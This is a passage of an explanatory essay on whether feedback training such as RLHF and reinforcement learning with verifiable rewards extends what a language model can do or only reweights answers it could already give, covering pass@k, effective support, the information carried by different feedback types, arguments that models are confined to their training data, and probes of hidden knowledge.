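# Whether feedback from outside the training data can extend what a model can do, or only reweight what it already has

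## What would it mean to extend a model rather than reweight it?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from a very large body of writing and generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers usually train them further by having them attempt tasks, collecting feedback on the attempts (a person's rating, the result of a software test, or a corrected version), and adjusting the network so that better attempts become more frequent. Researchers disagree about what this further training adds. Some think feedback can lead a model to answers it could not have reached from its original data. Others think it only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give, a change called reweighting or sharpening.

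Extending a model and reweighting it can be hard to tell apart, as a small programming problem shows. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, on 164 hand-written problems. One problem was to write a function that undoes a simple cipher, which rotates each group of three characters by one place. The 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote a working function about once in 200 attempts. Suppose a user asks once and gets a wrong program. A person then marks several hundred attempts as right or wrong, the developers train the model on those marks, and the next time the user asks, it succeeds on the first try. To the user, the model seems to have learned to undo the cipher, but it could already produce a working program, and the training may only have made that more likely. If Codex had failed a billion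 times in a row before the training, the same success would need another explanation.

### The terms of the dispute

A model's training examples are a finite sample from a probability distribution called the training distribution. The trained model has its own distribution over answers. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A higher "temperature" setting during sampling spreads the choice over more tokens, and "top-p" truncation discards the least likely ones.

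The base model is the model before the feedback training being studied. For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly started from models that had only had their first training on text. For programming, they started from models already trained to follow instructions. The main base model in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) was a small one that had already learned from a much stronger model. A finding that "the base model could do it already" therefore means different things in different experiments.

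Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correctly written standalone functions, its success rate with one attempt per problem rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. If the example answers come from a stronger "teacher" model, the procedure is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge outputs, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the reward model scores each new answer, and the model is updated using that score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of its earlier self. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model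 with an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

### Outside which distribution?

Sceptics often say that a model cannot leave its training distribution. That phrase is ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post about images that fool classifiers. Suppose a video game involves pressing buttons for twenty minutes, and consider every possible run together with its score. If someone presses at random, the chance of beating even the first mini-boss may be below one in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Now suppose a model is trained on a million recorded random runs. Almost certainly, none of those runs gets past the mini-boss.

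A run that beats the mini-boss belongs to the distribution, because the process that generated the data could have produced it, but it is new in the ordinary sense because nothing like it appears in the sample. Another participant pointed out that statistical guarantees that a fitted model resembles its source depend on having data points near the case in question, and that runs this rare have almost no influence on the training loss. A model can therefore fit its million runs as well as any model could and still be very wrong about what happens after the mini-boss.

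The trained model might have learned to dodge and jump from the recorded runs and combine these skills well enough to win one time in a thousand, or it might never win. We can't tell which from the true distribution or the sample. To judge whether feedback has extended the model, we need to compare what it produces before and after the feedback.

### Reach, skill and representation

Even with that comparison fixed, "extend" can mean three different things. It can mean that the model now produces solutions it practically never produced before. It can also mean that the model has acquired a skill, an operation it could not carry out at all. In the most demanding sense, it means that the network has formed internal patterns encoding something it did not previously encode.

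In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string by one place, and adding three to the first digit modulo ten. Each model performed either operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone. When asked for sequences that mixed the two, none of the models solved any of the 150 problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu treats this condition, in which the component skills are present but the full solutions are out of reach, as one of three starting conditions for later training.

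*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) shows the reverse separation in arithmetic problems that have several families of valid solution. Reinforcement learning made some of those families vanish from the model's answers. The study distinguishes an access failure, in which the model never starts a valid solution, from an execution failure, in which it starts one but gets the arithmetic wrong. The evidence pointed to an access failure, because the largest single fall in likelihood came at the first number of the solution, which commits the model to one family or another. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts, it went on to a valid solution in 17.6% of cases. That is far from full recovery, but it shows that a model can stop producing an answer while keeping much of the ability to work it out.

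Neither experiment looked for new representations, and counting right answers could not have revealed them. An answer may become more frequent because existing features now affect the network's output differently, and features may also change without changing the answers. Supporting a claim about representations therefore requires measurements inside the network.

### Strict and effective support

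The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. Applied strictly to language models, this definition makes the dispute trivial. Wu and colleagues point out that the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so every finite text that the generation rules allow has some chance of appearing. On this definition, a base model already "has" a correct proof of any provable theorem, as long as the proof fits within its length limit, and no training could add anything. Yue and colleagues concede that even a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would eventually hit on the right reasoning, though not within any realistic budget. Strict support also depends on how the model is sampled. Top-p sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to exactly zero, so changing that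 one setting can add answers to the support or remove them without any training.

Effective support is the more useful notion. It is the set of answers likely enough to appear within a feasible number of samples. Wu and colleagues define it precisely for each question. Let *s* be the probability that one sampled answer to a question passes verification. The question counts as accessible if *s* exceeds a chosen threshold above zero. Extending the model then means raising *s* from below the threshold to above it, and reweighting means raising an *s* that was already above it.

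This definition largely makes extension a matter of heavy reweighting, with the experimenter choosing where to draw the line. The line depends on the budget and the sampling settings, as Qu stresses, and cases on the same side of it can differ enormously. A solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 may both lie within support, but the second is far harder to find and reward. The definition is still useful because, for practical purposes, a model lacks an answer if producing it would take longer than anyone can wait.

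### Measuring reach with pass@k

The standard measurement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024). If the probability is one in a billion, that chance is about one in a million. A user who tries each problem once would see the model fail at both, while an experimenter with 1,024 attempts would probably call the first problem solvable and almost certainly call the second impossible. If training raises both success rates to one half, it has reweighted the model on the first problem and extended it on the second.

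Nobody knows *s* in advance, so researchers must estimate pass@k from samples. Chen and colleagues draw *n* samples per problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of *k* contains no correct answer. It is tempting to put the observed rate *c*/*n* into the simpler formula instead, but that estimate comes out too low on average. With one success in 200 samples and *k* = 100, the simpler formula gives 39%. The unbiased estimator gives 50%, since a random half of the samples has an even chance of including the one that worked.

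A model can solve many more problems when it gets more attempts at each. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. This is why Yue and colleagues used pass@k at large *k* to measure which problems a model can solve at all. The dispute over RLVR is largely about their finding that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k as *k* increases.

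This measure can overstate a model's ability in mathematics, because a model can reason badly and still reach the right number, and more attempts produce more lucky hits. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest questions it had answered correctly in one set of school problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions. The score also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps only when there are many attempts.

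The most common mistake is to treat a few failures as proof that a model cannot solve a problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all eight of its initial attempts. Over the course of training, the model solved about 65% of them at some point. But eight straight failures rule out, at the usual 95% level, only success rates above about 31%, so they cannot show whether any of the problems began outside the model's effective support. The number of problems solved at some point also rises simply because the model makes more attempts. Average accuracy on the same problems reached about 49%, which is also a cumulative figure but is harder to explain by luck and suggests real improvement. After 8,192 straight failures, the corresponding limit is about one in 2,700, which is stronger evidence but still leaves open a small chance of success.

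### How much an outside signal carries

Whether feedback can take a model past such a limit should depend in part on how much information the feedback contains. The table lists types of feedback in rough order from least information to most. Its entries for ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations follow the formal definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

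| Signal | What arrives | How much it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Score (outcome reward) | One number for a finished answer | At most one bit if right or wrong; about 3.3 bits on a ten-point scale |
| Comparison | Which of two answers is better | One bit, or slightly more if ties count |
| Step-by-step score (process reward) | One number for each step | Up to one bit per step for right-or-wrong marks, and the place of the error |
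| Written comment | A few sentences on an attempt | Can locate a fault, name a broken requirement or suggest a fix |
| Correction | An improved version of part of the attempt | The replacement for the faulty part |
| Demonstration | A complete good answer, independent of the model's attempts | A target for every token |
| Observation from an environment | Program output, an error message, a measurement | No fixed limit; may include facts that nobody involved knew |

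This order is approximate. A ten-point rating can carry more information than a comparison, and an environment may return only "test failed". According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), corrections and demonstrations differ in kind, because a demonstration is absolute and a correction is relative to an attempt already made. A demonstration also almost always covers more, such as a whole episode rather than a few steps. More information doesn't guarantee better learning, however. When Metz and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback in ten control tasks, descriptive feedback, which attaches a value to a type of situation, generally produced the best results, ahead of full demonstrations.

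Even so, forms of feedback differ widely in how much information they carry. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a binary reward or a preference label at one bit per attempt, distillation at the dense end, and written comments in between. Many people infer from this difference that rewards can only bring out what is already in the model. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes their reasoning, which is that fine-tuning gets an error signal on every token, while reinforcement learning gets one number after an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One experimental result consistent with this comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, where training a small set of added parameters worked as well for reinforcement learning as training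 the whole network. The lab had expected this on information-theoretic grounds.

The inference is not yet justified, because picking out a rare answer takes few bits, only about thirty for an answer with a probability of one in a billion. But a score supplies those bits slowly. A right-or-wrong mark carries a full bit on average only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it carries about a hundredth of a bit. At one in a billion, it carries about three hundred-millionths, so thirty bits would take about a billion attempts. A person who looks at the failed cipher program and writes "rotate each group of three the other way" can supply as much information in one line, provided that the model can already act on the advice.

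## Why might an agent be confined to its training distribution?

A written correction can only help a model that is able to use something its own data did not contain. Many critics of language models doubt that they can do this to any great extent. Their doubt extends to agents, which are models that choose actions, such as running a program, and then carry on from the results. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

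1. Training fits a model to the distribution that its data came from.
2. An agent acts by sampling from that fit.
3. Whatever it then learns from its own samples lies on the same distribution.
4. Feedback on those samples only selects among them.
5. The agent can therefore move along the distribution but never off it.

This argument works only if "distribution" means the same thing in every step. If it comes to mean the model's strict support (all outputs to which the model assigns nonzero probability), the conclusion is trivially true.

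### Who holds versions of the argument

*Columbia CS Professor* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, says of language models that "these models navigate, they do not create". In *Language models* (2025), the computer scientist Vishal Misra makes this claim with a thought experiment about a language model trained only on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. He thinks it would refine Newton's mechanics and connect existing results creatively, but would never derive relativity, because that requires rejecting absolute time and building a new conceptual structure. He calls the structure that models already have a "Bayesian manifold". A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, and "Bayesian" refers to the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

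The thought experiment's dates don't work, because Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and a model trained on physics up to 1915 would have read about it. The data would have to stop at 1905, or the target would have to be general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (Misra, 2026) gives a reason for the limit that does not depend on this example. The digits of pi look random, so they are complex by Shannon entropy, a statistical measure of surprise. Yet a program of a few lines can generate all of them, so pi is very simple by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest such program. Misra argues that deep learning captures the statistics of outputs but misses the program that generates them.

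*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, also uses general relativity as its test case. Zahavy divides reasoning into deduction (working out what follows from given premises), induction (finding patterns in data) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He thinks language models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but cannot do the abduction that produces new axioms. As evidence, he notes that before 1915, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein got further by imagining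 a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth. However, Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

Jeremy Howard, who helped pioneer the fine-tuning of language models, said in a podcast interview released in March 2026 that models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution, or at least can't do it well. He compared them to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which shoots off in odd directions past the last point. In his own research, he said, he sees models go from clever to hopeless several times a day. François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, had similarly described language models in February 2024 as a big curve fit that works by memorisation and interpolation.

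Howard also granted that the distribution is so large, and its parts combine in so many ways, that nobody yet knows where the limits are. *Centaur Math* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, makes a similar point, that AI doesn't yet think outside the box, "though it has a very large box". This concession weakens the argument considerably. When Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust, Howard counted it as interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code. If every recombination counts as interpolation, the claim that models are confined to their training distribution rules out very little. The claim also needs some way of telling in advance which tasks lie outside the distribution, because it explains nothing if the only sign is that the model failed.

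### Does fitting the data confine a model to it?

A point can be defined as lying "between" the data points if it falls inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that this test is useless for the data that networks usually handle. Once the data has more than about a hundred dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones.

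A rough calculation shows why a new point is likely to fall outside the hull when the data has many dimensions. To be inside, a point must at least lie between the smallest and largest recorded values on every dimension. With 1,000 data points whose values vary independently, a new point has a 999/1,001 chance, or about 99.8%, of meeting this condition on any one dimension. If there are 10,000 dimensions, its chance of meeting the condition on all of them is about two in a billion. A colour picture 58 pixels square has over 10,000 dimensions, because each pixel has three values. So an image classifier that correctly labels a new photograph is, in this sense, extrapolating.

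This rules out the convex hull as the boundary, but it doesn't show that models can generalize without limit. A critic can reply that real data lies on a thin curved surface within the high-dimensional space, and that a model is competent only near that surface. This is closer to Misra's view. But it leaves open how near is near enough, and the hull was attractive because it seemed to answer that question.

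What a network does away from its training data also depends on how it is built. A trained network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a simple network has learned from examples of y = 2x, all with x between 0 and 1. Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and the last piece continues past the examples, so at x = 100 the network may well give an answer close to 200. If the examples had come from a sine wave, a straight line would be badly wrong. Howard's runaway curve is therefore a real risk, but whether it happens depends on how well the network's built-in tendencies match the rule that generated the data.

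Misra's own experiments show that a network can come close to ideal reasoning in one version of a task and fail in another. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on input-output pairs from a hidden function. In one task with 16 symbols, the function was either a rotation, which adds the same number every time and wraps round at 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. An ideal reasoner who starts with even odds should be 94% sure of a rotation after seeing two pairs that fit one, and 99.5% sure after three. The network came close to this ideal when the symbols were ordinary numbers, but it failed completely when the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence. Making the network 112 times larger did not help.

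The same change of symbols did not hurt performance when the network had to recognise functions that return the original input when applied twice. That property depends only on how the symbols relate to each other and involves no arithmetic. A network that recognises it even as the symbols' meanings keep changing has learned something more general than the sequences in its data. This is some evidence against the view that deep learning captures only the statistics of outputs.

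These experiments do help to make the "navigating" claim precise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is proportional to the probability it started with:

P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H).

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. The networks were choosing between types of function they had seen in training, so they never needed a new hypothesis. A model that keeps its weights fixed and only reads evidence in its prompt might be stuck in this way. Feedback training changes the weights, so it can change the hypotheses the model starts from. It is also uncertain how far this picture applies to large models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which used networks of two to three million parameters, leaves open whether similar manifolds arise in large models trained on ordinary text. The forum post *Creativity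 Beyond the Manifold* claims that they do, and that models can explore this geometry but not change it. Its author calls this a hypothesis and concedes that recent mathematical discoveries by AI systems challenge its strongest form.

### Acting can take an agent off its data

An agent can leave its training data simply by acting, even if it samples its actions from a model fitted to that data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Shaking the foundations* with a game that has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is, so they always open the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

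Now the model plays the game itself. Based on the recordings, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data, but the true chance is one half. If it opens the box and finds a frog, it faces a sequence that never occurred in training, so it has no basis in its data for predicting what comes next.

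The model mistakenly treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize was. The expert's choice was evidence only because the expert knew the location. Ortega and colleagues correct this by distinguishing actions the agent observes from actions it takes, which they write as do(*a*). If θ is the location of the prize, P(θ | *a*) rises to certainty after the expert's action, while P(θ | do(*a*)) stays at one half. They write that an agent learns nothing from its actions themselves, "but only from their effects". For example, finding a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2, which is a full bit of information the agent did not have before.

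This problem arises whenever the demonstrators had relevant information that the data leaves out, as people who write text nearly always do. It fades if the agent can observe enough to infer what they knew. The example is evidence against the idea that an agent can never leave its distribution, but here the agent leaves it by making a mistake rather than a discovery. It needs an observation from outside to correct the mistake.

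### A model alone with its own output

If no such observation arrives, the case for confinement is strong. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *D* the training data, *M* the trained model and *Y* the text it generates. The data depends on the world, the model on the data, and the text on the model:

W → D → M → Y.

For any chain like this, a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

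I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(W; Y) is the average number of bits that *Y* reveals about *W*. Retraining the model on its own text adds further links to the chain and cannot raise the total. If nothing in the data bears on how a new alloy behaves when heated, the model can write about the alloy for ever without finding out.

In practice, a closed loop tends to lose information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output. Rare content disappeared early, and later models eventually produced degenerate text. This effect, called model collapse, can result from sampling alone. If a phrase has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any given sentence, there is about a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 sampled sentences. A successor trained only on those sentences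 is unlikely to produce the phrase, and nothing later in the loop restores it.

That result concerns output that nobody has checked. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), studied what happens when a verifier filters the generated examples before the next round of training. They tried this on a matrix calculation and on news summaries. Training on unfiltered output caused collapse in both tasks, and filtering prevented it, even with imperfect verifiers. The data processing inequality allows for this, because a verifier can bring in information of its own. If *F* is the verifier's verdict on the text and *M′* is the retrained model, the limit becomes

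I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; F | D, Y).

The last term is the information about the world that the verdict adds to what is already in the data and the text. It is zero when the verdict comes from the model's opinion of its own work, and it can be positive when the verdict depends on a measurement or on a person who knows something that isn't in the data.

The inequality also doesn't account for the work of computation. In Misra's example, the billionth digit of pi contains no information beyond the short program that generates it, but someone who has the program and hasn't run it still doesn't know the digit. Similarly, a model may have the rules of chess or arithmetic without having worked out their consequences. A closed loop prevents the model from learning new facts about the world, but it could still learn many of these consequences through practice, as long as it can check its own work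 against the rules.

### Does feedback only select?

The argument for confinement therefore depends mostly on the premise that feedback can only select among things the agent has already produced. A closed loop confines an agent only while it stays closed, and outside feedback opens it unless that premise holds.

The premise is correct for right-or-wrong marks on a single batch of answers, because marking answers doesn't produce new ones. But training on the marks changes the model, so its next batch is different, and many rounds of selection can arrive at answers that were nowhere in the first batch. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right one time in ten. It then produces a fully correct answer about once in ten billion attempts. If the feedback marks each step, training can make the first step reliable, then the next, and each new step takes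 only about ten attempts to find. Feedback that marks only finished answers doesn't help until the model produces a fully correct one. Whether selection confines a model therefore depends on what gets marked. A later section covers the formal result on how selection changes a model's probabilities.

Zahavy's argument is mostly about missing feedback. He argues that Newton's theory left no error to learn from, and he proposes a simulated world in which an agent can intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens inside. If that would work, then signals from outside the training text can take a model further. His history also contains more of a signal than his conclusion suggests. By his own account, Einstein was prompted by a clash between Newton's action at a distance and the field theory of electromagnetism. Zahavy accepts that an AI could plausibly detect such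 a contradiction, but doubts that it could choose the right axioms to resolve it.

According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), embodiment may be enough for abduction but does not appear to be necessary in every case. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit as still under debate, now that laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by AI systems such as Co-Scientist. But a successful hypothesis does not prove that the system reached it by abduction, as *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* points out.

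Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested a narrower ability: whether a model can abandon its usual answer when told something that rules it out. They gave models incomplete tables to fill in. In the simplest puzzle, the natural completion is a set with a single item. The added constraints allow at most three items and require an operation that leaves one particular item in place, moves at least one other, and restores everything when applied twice. The only solution is a set of three items in which the operation swaps the other two. On a related family of puzzles, three commercial models gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct completion in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the puzzles, fourteen models gave the natural completion only once in 13,300 constrained answers.

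The test shows that a few sentences from outside can move a model from an answer it gives almost every time to one it otherwise hardly ever gives, without changing its weights. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) calls this context-directed extrapolation, in which the model extends patterns from its training data in a direction set by the prompt and hallucinates when it extends them incorrectly. Because the researchers supplied the constraints, the test does not show that a model could have proposed them itself, as Einstein did.

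Constraints like these, corrections, and observations such as seeing a frog in the box do not select among answers the model has already given. A correction, for example, may contain text the model would never have produced. The premise that feedback only selects is therefore false in these cases, and how far the feedback can take a model depends on what the model can do with it. The argument for confinement is much harder to rebut when the only feedback is a mark on a finished answer, because the model has to produce a good answer before it can be rewarded for one.

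## How does an unfamiliar input differ from unlearned knowledge?

A model may fail to produce a good answer because the question arrives in a strange form, or because it never learned what the answer depends on. People describe both problems as being "outside the training distribution", but they call for different remedies. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. Unlearned knowledge is a fact or skill that the model did not acquire in training, however ordinary the question looks. Either can occur without the other, which gives four cases:

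| | The model has the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | "What is the capital of France?" | "Who won last week's election?", when the model's training data ends a year earlier |
| **Unfamiliar input** | "Waht is teh captial of Farnce?" | The election question with every word misspelt |

The election question is the easiest case to overlook because the training data contains thousands of similarly worded questions. But the election took place after the training cutoff, the date when that data ends, so the answer isn't in it.

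Researchers who work on image classifiers draw a similar distinction. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) separates covariate shift, where known classes appear in a new form, from semantic shift, where the classes are ones the model never learned. Suppose a classifier has learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle, including cats. It should still label a grainy photograph of a cat "cat" (covariate shift), but it should decline to pick any of its ten classes for a photograph of a house number (semantic shift). Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y | x), the correct label for a given input.

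Covariate shift matches the lower left cell of the table well. Semantic shift is a looser match for missing knowledge, because a house number looks unlike a cat or a lorry, so both the input and the class are new. A system that detects unusual-looking pictures can often detect this shift, but it would not flag the election question as unusual.

### Strange questions, new questions and missing answers

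To isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, researchers need to know what a model has seen. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When they put a typo in every word of a story, the number of active features in one layer rose by nearly 30%. The stories were otherwise the same, so the change in spelling caused the increase.

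They also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The typos removed no facts from the models, so the losses must come from how the models handled the text, except where a typo changed a question's meaning. But GPT-4o mini lost about seven points when 5% of the words had typos and only about six more when 75% did. If typos were the only cause, the larger increase would probably do more damage, so part of the first drop may have another cause.

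Quiz shows supply new questions in a familiar form. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-14B on all 529,939 available clues from 41 seasons of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The model answered 67.0% of them correctly, and 65% of the 8,950 clues broadcast after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorised.

Noever and McKee interpret this as out-of-distribution reach, but a new clue may depend on a fact the model has already learned. They note that the show tests general knowledge going back to ancient history. The result is good evidence that the model can answer new questions about things it has learned, but little evidence about how it handles things it hasn't. The score would fall by about the two points observed if 3% of the new clues depended on recent events and the model missed all of those. Claude Opus 4.8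 scored 96% on a sample of 300 clues from the whole archive and 95% on 300 of the later ones. Those later clues came after Qwen's cutoff, but Opus is a much newer model and may have seen some of them in training.

An input can be far from the training data even when that data already determines the answer. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) sampled the function sin(x² + y²) at 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and asked for its value at points between 2.2 and 4 units out. A sine wave repeats every 2π, so a point about 2.7 units out has the same value as a point 1 unit out. For 56.3% of the distant points, anyone who has worked out the rule can get the answer from the training data in this way.

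A program that searched through formulas found the rule and answered those queries with almost no error. A group of six neural networks did about as badly on them as on the other 43.7%. A detector based on distance from the training data would have been misleading, because the points with a settled answer were on average farther from the data than the rest. However, the search program had the sine function among its building blocks and could not find the rule without it. Whether data "already contains" an answer therefore depends on which rules the learner can represent.

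Rocha and colleagues also distinguish failed search, where the system can express the right answer but its training or computation does not find it, from missing knowledge, where nobody has given the system the facts it needs. A neural network returns a confident answer either way, while a logic program stops when it lacks a premise, so a person can see what is missing and add it. They also say that a network cannot take in a new fact without retraining, but this is too strong for language models, which can often use a fact placed in the prompt.

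### Knowledge that is stored but not retrieved

The table lists knowledge as either present or absent, but a model can also store a fact and fail to retrieve it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li demonstrated this in 2023 with models trained on invented biographies. If each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could learn the text and still fail to answer most direct questions about its subject, even after training on questions about other people. They answered far better when the biographies appeared in several wordings. In the same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name her son when given her name.

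Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed a way to measure the difference between what a model stores and what it says. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, give each one a score, and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all right–wrong pairs).

The score can come from the model's outward behaviour, such as the probability it gives to each answer or its reply when asked whether an answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe gives a higher K than every outward score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

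One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, asking it to judge each answer ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

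Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best outward score did, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Those answers were outside the model's effective support for that number of attempts. If later training makes the model give one of them, the training has extended what the model can produce without necessarily teaching it a fact.

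"Knowledge" may be the wrong word here, because picking out a right answer from those supplied is easier than recalling it, and a probe might succeed using loose associations between names. The retrieval problem still matters in practice. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to only 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

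### Can rewards improve recall?

If a fact is stored but hard to retrieve, a signal that contains no facts might be enough to bring it out. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that making models skip their written reasoning worsened recall by 6.9% on average, while telling them to think step by step improved it by 0.8%. Neither change gives the model any new information about the subject.

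In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions without written reasoning, with a right-or-wrong mark on each answer as the only reward. They removed every test question that asked for a fact covered in training, so the marks could not have taught the models the test answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's accuracy still rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The average relative gain across models and question sets was about 27%.

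Most of these gains appear to come from reweighting. After training, the models got about as many questions right in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the gap between the trained and original models was much smaller. Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to every test question from each original model. Among questions where the original model's most likely answer was wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none.

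The repairs in that last group could be facts that were very hard for the original model to retrieve, or facts it would have produced with a little more sampling, since a success rate of up to about 2.3% is still plausible after 128 failures. Some may also be better guesses. Still, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result. Training two Qwen models with rewards improved their recall of common held-out facts that they had previously been unable to produce.

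Rewards helped Llama much more on Natural Questions than supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, which lowered its accuracy slightly, to 29.5%. Most of the information a written answer adds beyond a reward concerns one fact, and the test asked about others. Rewards trained the model on its own attempts, which seems to have improved recall more generally. This worked only when the model sometimes found the right answer. Rewards produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions on which the original models scored about 4% to 5%.

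### Teaching a model facts it lacks

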